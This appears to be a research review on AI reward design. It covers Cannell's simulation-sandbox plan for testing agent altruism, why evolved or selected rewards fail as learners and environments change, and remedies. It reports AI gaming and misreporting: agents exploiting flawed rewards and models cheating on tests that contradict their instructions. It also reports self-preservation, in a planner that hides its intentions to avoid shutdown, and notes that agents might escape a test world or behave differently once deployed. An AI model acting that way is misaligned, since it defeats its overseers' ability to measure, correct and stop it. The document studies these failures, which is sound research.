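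Jacob Cannell wants to make the mistakes inside simulations. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), he proposes agents that start out selfish and become altruistic as they grow up:

1. A young agent seeks "empowerment", which roughly means the ability to affect its own future. This gives it a reason to explore and learn before it has any other goals.
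2. It lives among other agents and learns to predict them, so it forms an internal model of what they want.
3. A simple built-in circuit, which becomes active in similar situations, helps the reward function to find that model among everything else the agent has learned. Cannell thinks that the brain connects its innate drives to learned concepts in this way.
4. The agent's reward gradually shifts from its own empowerment to the values or empowerment of others.

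For the third step, researchers could find the right circuit in an early agent, simplify it and build it into later ones, whereas evolution could never copy a learned circuit between brains. Cannell expects the timing of the fourth step to be difficult, because an agent that becomes altruistic too early may not learn enough, and one that stays selfish too long may never change.

The agents would live in worlds with magic in place of modern technology and would have no concept of a computer. People would watch from outside and score the agents' altruism, but the agents would never receive the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges. Developers would keep the designs that scored well and try them in larger worlds. Cannell even wants to avoid religions with a final judgement, because an agent that expected a reward in heaven might behave well for selfish reasons.

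In the last test, an agent that has won great power must either die to bring all the other agents back to life and give them lasting power, or rule forever while they stay dead. Researchers could also show the losing agents several finished worlds and ask which one they would like to return to.

*LOVE in a simbox* (2022), a review named after Cannell's abbreviation for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", calls the idea of testing an agent's values in a simulation very interesting and potentially important. Critics see a conflict between making the simulation realistic enough for the test and keeping the agent from escaping. The agent might also behave well in the simulation but change in the real world, where it would have more computing power and more options. Byrnes mentions a simpler mismatch, where an AI in a test world learns compassion for other AIs but not for humans.

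Cannell replies that agents should meet many kinds of others with different values, so that they learn to help whoever is there rather than one particular group. He compares simulated tests of AI to the simulations engineers run for cars and nuclear weapons, and considers it reckless to first test a powerful AI in the real world.

Variety in training would probably help, but the simulations test a design rather than the agent that people would eventually use. Cannell plans a final training run outside the simulation, where a new agent of the same design would learn from real human knowledge. It would know about computers, reward functions and the tests themselves, which the earlier agents were prevented from learning about. If Byrnes is right that an AI's surroundings shape it for as long as it keeps learning, an agent's kindness in a simulated world of magic is limited evidence of how its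 successor would treat people.

No one has yet shown that a drive of the kind Byrnes or Cannell describes works in a capable AI. Cannell suggests that the simplest useful world for a first attempt could be a text adventure run by a language model, in which the agents type what they want to do and say.

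## Why a selected reward can fail later

Byrnes's and Cannell's designs would have to keep working in untested agents and environments. Many evolved or learned rewards have failed to do this. Pursuing the reward did not lead to the intended outcome because the learner changed, the environment changed, the harm came late, or the measure of success was only a proxy for what people wanted.

| What went wrong | Cases | What the search left out |
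|---|---|---|
| The learner changed | Rewards tuned to one learning algorithm that did badly with another | Other learners |
| The environment changed | Mayflies and solar panels; butterflies and plantain; people and contraception | The new surroundings |
| The harm came late | Tree senility; a loss function that worked for 128 updates and then failed | The rest of the agent's life |
| The success measure was a stand-in | A humanoid selected for height that only crouched; a Pong agent selected for points scored, whatever it lost | Part of what the designer wanted |

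Some cases fit more than one row. Ackley and Littman's creatures got better at staying in the trees as they aged, so both skill and timing contributed to the failure. A bad success measure is a separate problem. Singh and colleagues take the fitness measure as given, so a reward can be optimal by their definition and still be wrong for the designer.

### A worked example with two rewards

The best reward can become the worst when agents learn better, as an invented example shows. An agent spends a share x of its time hiding in trees and the rest looking for food. Its fitness is 4x(1 − x), which is highest when it divides its time equally and zero when it does only one. Newborn agents never climb trees, and a skill s between 0 and 1 determines how much learning can change that.

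- Reward A is the time spent in trees. A perfect learner would stay there permanently, and a learner of skill s reaches x = s.
- Reward B is highest for an equal balance of shelter and food. A perfect learner reaches x = 0.5, and a learner of skill s reaches x = s/2.

| Skill | Time in trees under A | Fitness under A | Time in trees under B | Fitness under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.75 | 12.5% | 0.44 |
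| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.96 | 30% | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.96 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 50% | 1 |

Reward A favours far too much time in the trees, but a learner of skill 0.5 gets only halfway there, which happens to be the right amount. Under B, the same learner spends too little time in the trees, so selection among agents of this skill favours A. The two rewards do equally well at a skill of 2/3. Above that, A does increasingly badly, and the most skilled agents under A never eat.

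A change in the environment can reverse the order of A and B even if skill stays the same. Suppose the carnivores disappear, so hiding is useless and fitness is 1 − x. At a skill of 0.5, A now gives a fitness of 0.5 and B gives 0.75.

Suppose the carnivores are back and an agent's skill rises steadily from 0 at birth to 1 in old age. Agents reproduce until their skill reaches 0.6. During that time A gives higher fitness than B, averaging 0.72 against 0.48, so agents with A leave one and a half times as many young. B overtakes A only after reproduction has ended, when the formula measures how well an agent is doing rather than how many young it has. A mutation that replaced A with B at a skill of 2/3 would save the old agents from starving but add no descendants, so selection would not favour it.

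### Weak selection late in life

Biologists use the same reasoning to explain why animals age. In the 1940s or earlier, J. B. S. Haldane argued that nothing selects against genes that act only after the reproductive period (Giaimo, 2021, *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing*). Peter Medawar extended the argument to animals that can still reproduce.

Lehtonen (2020), in *Longevity and the drift barrier*, retells Medawar's thought experiment about 1,000 test tubes. Each month a random 10% of them break, and the survivors reproduce to keep the number constant. The tubes never wear out, but only about one in 38,000 would last 100 months. If every tube carried a device that shattered it at 100 months, the device would hardly ever go off, so selection against it would be extremely weak.

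Lehtonen turns this into a formula. Suppose adults die at a constant rate μ and start to reproduce at age b. The strength of selection against a mutation that kills at a later age a is

e^(−μ(a − b)).

In a population with an effective size of N (roughly, the number of individuals that breed), chance outweighs selection once the strength of selection falls below 1/N. For an animal that matures at age b and has a yearly death rate of μ, this happens at age b + ln(N)/μ. If the animal matures at 2 and has a yearly death rate of 0.1, the limit is about 94 years when N is 10,000, and only about 140 years when N is a hundred times larger. Even a fatal innate preference could spread by chance if it kills only after this age.

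William Hamilton worked out in 1966 how selection weakens for mutations with small effects. In a simplified form, the strength of selection on survival at age a is proportional to

Σ l(y) m(y) e^(−ry), summed over all ages y from a onwards,

where l(y) is the chance of surviving to age y, m(y) is the number of young at that age, and r is the growth rate of the population. The sum is the reproduction still to come. According to *Mutation Accumulation May Be a Minor Force in Shaping Life History Traits*, the share that remains falls from 100% at maturity to 0% at the last reproduction. In the worked example, it reaches zero at a skill of 0.6, just before A starts to do worse than B.

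Late harm can become common in two main ways. A mutation that does harm only in old age can build up by chance. A mutation that helps the young can also spread despite harming the old, which is called antagonistic pleiotropy. Reward A and the liking for trees fit the second explanation. Biologists still disagree about which process matters more in nature. Giaimo also notes that some species do not seem to age, and that other ways of measuring selection do not always show it weakening with age. Weak selection late in life is therefore common but not universal.

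A search program creates a similar blind spot when it stops every trial at a fixed step. Short-horizon bias in meta-gradients is one result.

### Rewards that leave something out

Reward A fails because it leaves out food, which competes with shelter for the agent's time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about such omissions. In its model, a person always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot is rewarded for only some of these attributes and keeps changing the world until it cannot increase its reward any further.

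One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The person values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best division is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with 2, 4, 6 and 6 (values invented here), for a total of 18, and no amount can fall below zero. If its reward covers only revenue and engagement, it ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being. The total can rise at first, but it ends at about 14.1, below its starting value.

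The theorem gives conditions under which the loss of utility has no limit. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Then, for any u, however low, fully optimising a reward that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to u or below. This holds for any continuous reward that increases with each attribute it includes, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not closed and bounded for some u, the guarantee no longer covers every such reward.

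In practice, a bounded set means that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to ensure this if:

- each attribute adds to utility and uses up resources independently of the others;
- the utility gained per unit of resources keeps shrinking towards zero as an attribute grows;
- increasing an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

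These conditions are plausible for many things that people value, but the theorem concerns complete optimisation. It does not establish how long the early improvement lasts or how capable an agent must be to optimise beyond it. If an omitted attribute can fall only a little, or does not compete for resources, omitting it may do little harm.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the designer's wishes a fixed reward must contain to be safe in a very capable agent. Their lower bound is D/p, where D grows as safe outcomes become rarer and p is the highest average chance that such an agent could bring about any particular outcome. If p falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the bound rises a thousandfold. They suggest that a safe reward for a coding agent might take millions of terabytes to specify. But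 the proof assumes that learning the value of one group of similar outcomes gives no information about any other group. People's preferences are more regular, so the true requirement could be much smaller.

### Do more capable agents do worse?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this with agents far smaller than current language models. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. As they made the agents' networks larger, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them.

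In one case, a car had to join a motorway, and the reward was the average speed of all traffic instead of the average journey time. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road so that the motorway traffic never had to slow down. This raised the average speed while leaving the car's passengers stuck on the slip road.

The true reward did not fall in the other four cases. A larger Atari agent that was supposed to survive without shooting also scored more points, because it lasted long enough to pass more checkpoints. Some failures depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. Larger insulin agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they counted as failures because their treatment cost more.

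Results from newer models are mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using another model to judge which of two stories was better, and then rated the stories with a larger judge. When the training judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter model reached the highest quality but peaked at about step 130 of 460. A model half that size peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end. When the training judge gave only a verdict, larger models reached higher quality without this early decline.

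The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories, so a static test would have favored them, even though training with them usually gave worse results. However, the larger judge that scored those results came from the same family of models and, like the simpler judges, gave only verdicts, so it may have shared their biases. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from models trained with the simpler judges in 42 of them, which is close to even.

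Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about images with a reward that strongly encouraged refusing to answer. The share of answers that exploited this reward fell from 42.6% in the model with 2 billion parameters to 18.3% in the one with 32 billion, but 54.9% of the larger model's answers were worse than before this training. When the reward also checked the content of the answer, 11.9% of the larger model's answers exploited it and 26.4% were worse than before training.

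Two tests of coding agents seem to disagree. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combined them. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on the two sets of tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used tests that contradicted the written instructions, and found that more capable models generally cheated more often, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

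These results can both be right because a stronger agent is better at honest work and at finding exploits. SpecBench's tasks have honest solutions, and a weak agent can fail the hidden tests because it cannot build the program. In ImpossibleBench, no honest solution passes, so an agent can pass only by using an exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it concludes that the risks of reward hacking scale directly with capability.

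Training may matter more than model size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The review warns that comparisons between different models do not isolate the effect of size, and this comparison covers only one model family.

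Where the reward is wrong also matters. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares rewards whose errors fall at different levels of answer quality. A reward that ranks the best answers backwards can look acceptable under light optimisation and then collapse under strong optimisation. One that ranks the top 10% correctly can work well even if it ranks most of the rest wrongly. Reward A is wrong at the top. It agrees with fitness until the agent spends half its time in trees, so weak learners never reach the part where it is wrong.

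### Remedies and what they cost

A search could test each reward with stronger learners. In the worked example, testing at full skill selects B, but B gives a learner of skill 0.5 a quarter less fitness than A would. The search also needs more training runs, and the strongest learners may not exist yet. Including a few stronger learners may not be enough. If every level of skill from 0 to 1 counts equally, A and B tie, with an average fitness of 2/3. Pan and colleagues also found that failures can appear suddenly, so good results just below a threshold reveal little about what happens above it.

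Longer lifetimes help only if they include enough of the period when the harm occurs. An agent whose skill rises steadily from 0 to 1 has the same lifetime average under A and B, even if the search counts its old age in full. If it then lives for the same length of time at full skill, the averages become 0.33 for A and 0.83 for B. Running each trial for twice as long takes about twice the computation. Starting some trials with experienced agents, as Houthooft and colleagues did for their evolved loss function, takes less computation.

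A program has an advantage over natural selection because it can keep every agent alive and give old age as much weight as youth. An animal population has to be enormous for selection to act on even slightly later ages.

Varied environments protect against changes that resemble those in the search, and they helped the learning rule of Oh, Kemaev and colleagues on new games. But the mix of environments determines which reward the search selects. If half the worlds in the example have carnivores, A and B tie at a skill of 0.5, with 0.75 each. Adding environments also takes more computation and can favour a compromise reward that is not the best for any one of them. A search also cannot include a change that nobody has thought of, such as ranchers removing the cattle from a meadow.

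None of these remedies corrects a bad success measure, and a stronger learner may only find the measure's flaws sooner. Designers can keep some tests out of the search, as Zhao and colleagues did. In tasks with more than 25,000 lines of code, they found gaps of up to 100 percentage points between scores on the visible and hidden tests, and giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap. But someone has to write the hidden tests, and once a search selects on them they become another target, so a fair final check needs new ones.

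Another option is to limit how strongly the agent optimises its reward. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law": under a mild condition, even a small amount of information about a designer's wishes can produce a useful reward if the agent optimises it only weakly. In the worked example, an agent with A is perfect if its skill stays at 0.5. But the designer has to know where to stop, and the right point can change with the learner. With the reasoning judge, a stopping rule based on Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model would have let the 8-billion-parameter one train for about 190 steps past its peak. Stopping too early can also limit improvement. In another of their experiments, the models that training kept closest to their starting point improved the least.

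A designer who can correct the reward during an agent's life does not need to foresee every problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how this could work for the recommendation system. Its four quantities start at 2, 4, 6 and 6. Rewarding the two lowest, revenue and engagement, is right at first because raising them uses the fewest resources. Once all four reach 5, the same reward starts to do harm, and the designer should change it or stop the system.

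The guarantee of improvement requires the person to know which attributes matter most at each moment, which is difficult when some, such as community well-being, are very hard to measure. The system must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and must not sacrifice anything unless it uses the freed resources to raise its reward. Without the last condition, the choice with the best worst-case outcome is to switch the system off immediately. An alternative is a system that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. This prevents the harm, but it requires the system to protect things that nobody has listed.

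Feedback can also become expensive as optimisation gets stronger. Aouad and El Gadarri (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K measures how far the agent may move from its starting behaviour. When feedback is the limit, making twice as much optimisation useful requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Performance then rises by only about 40%. Their experiments used a large model to supply the feedback, and people would be slower and more expensive.

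Correction also fails if the agent can prevent it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot accepts each new reward and stops when the person switches it off. The capable planner Byrnes describes would violate this assumption because it hides its intentions to avoid being switched off.
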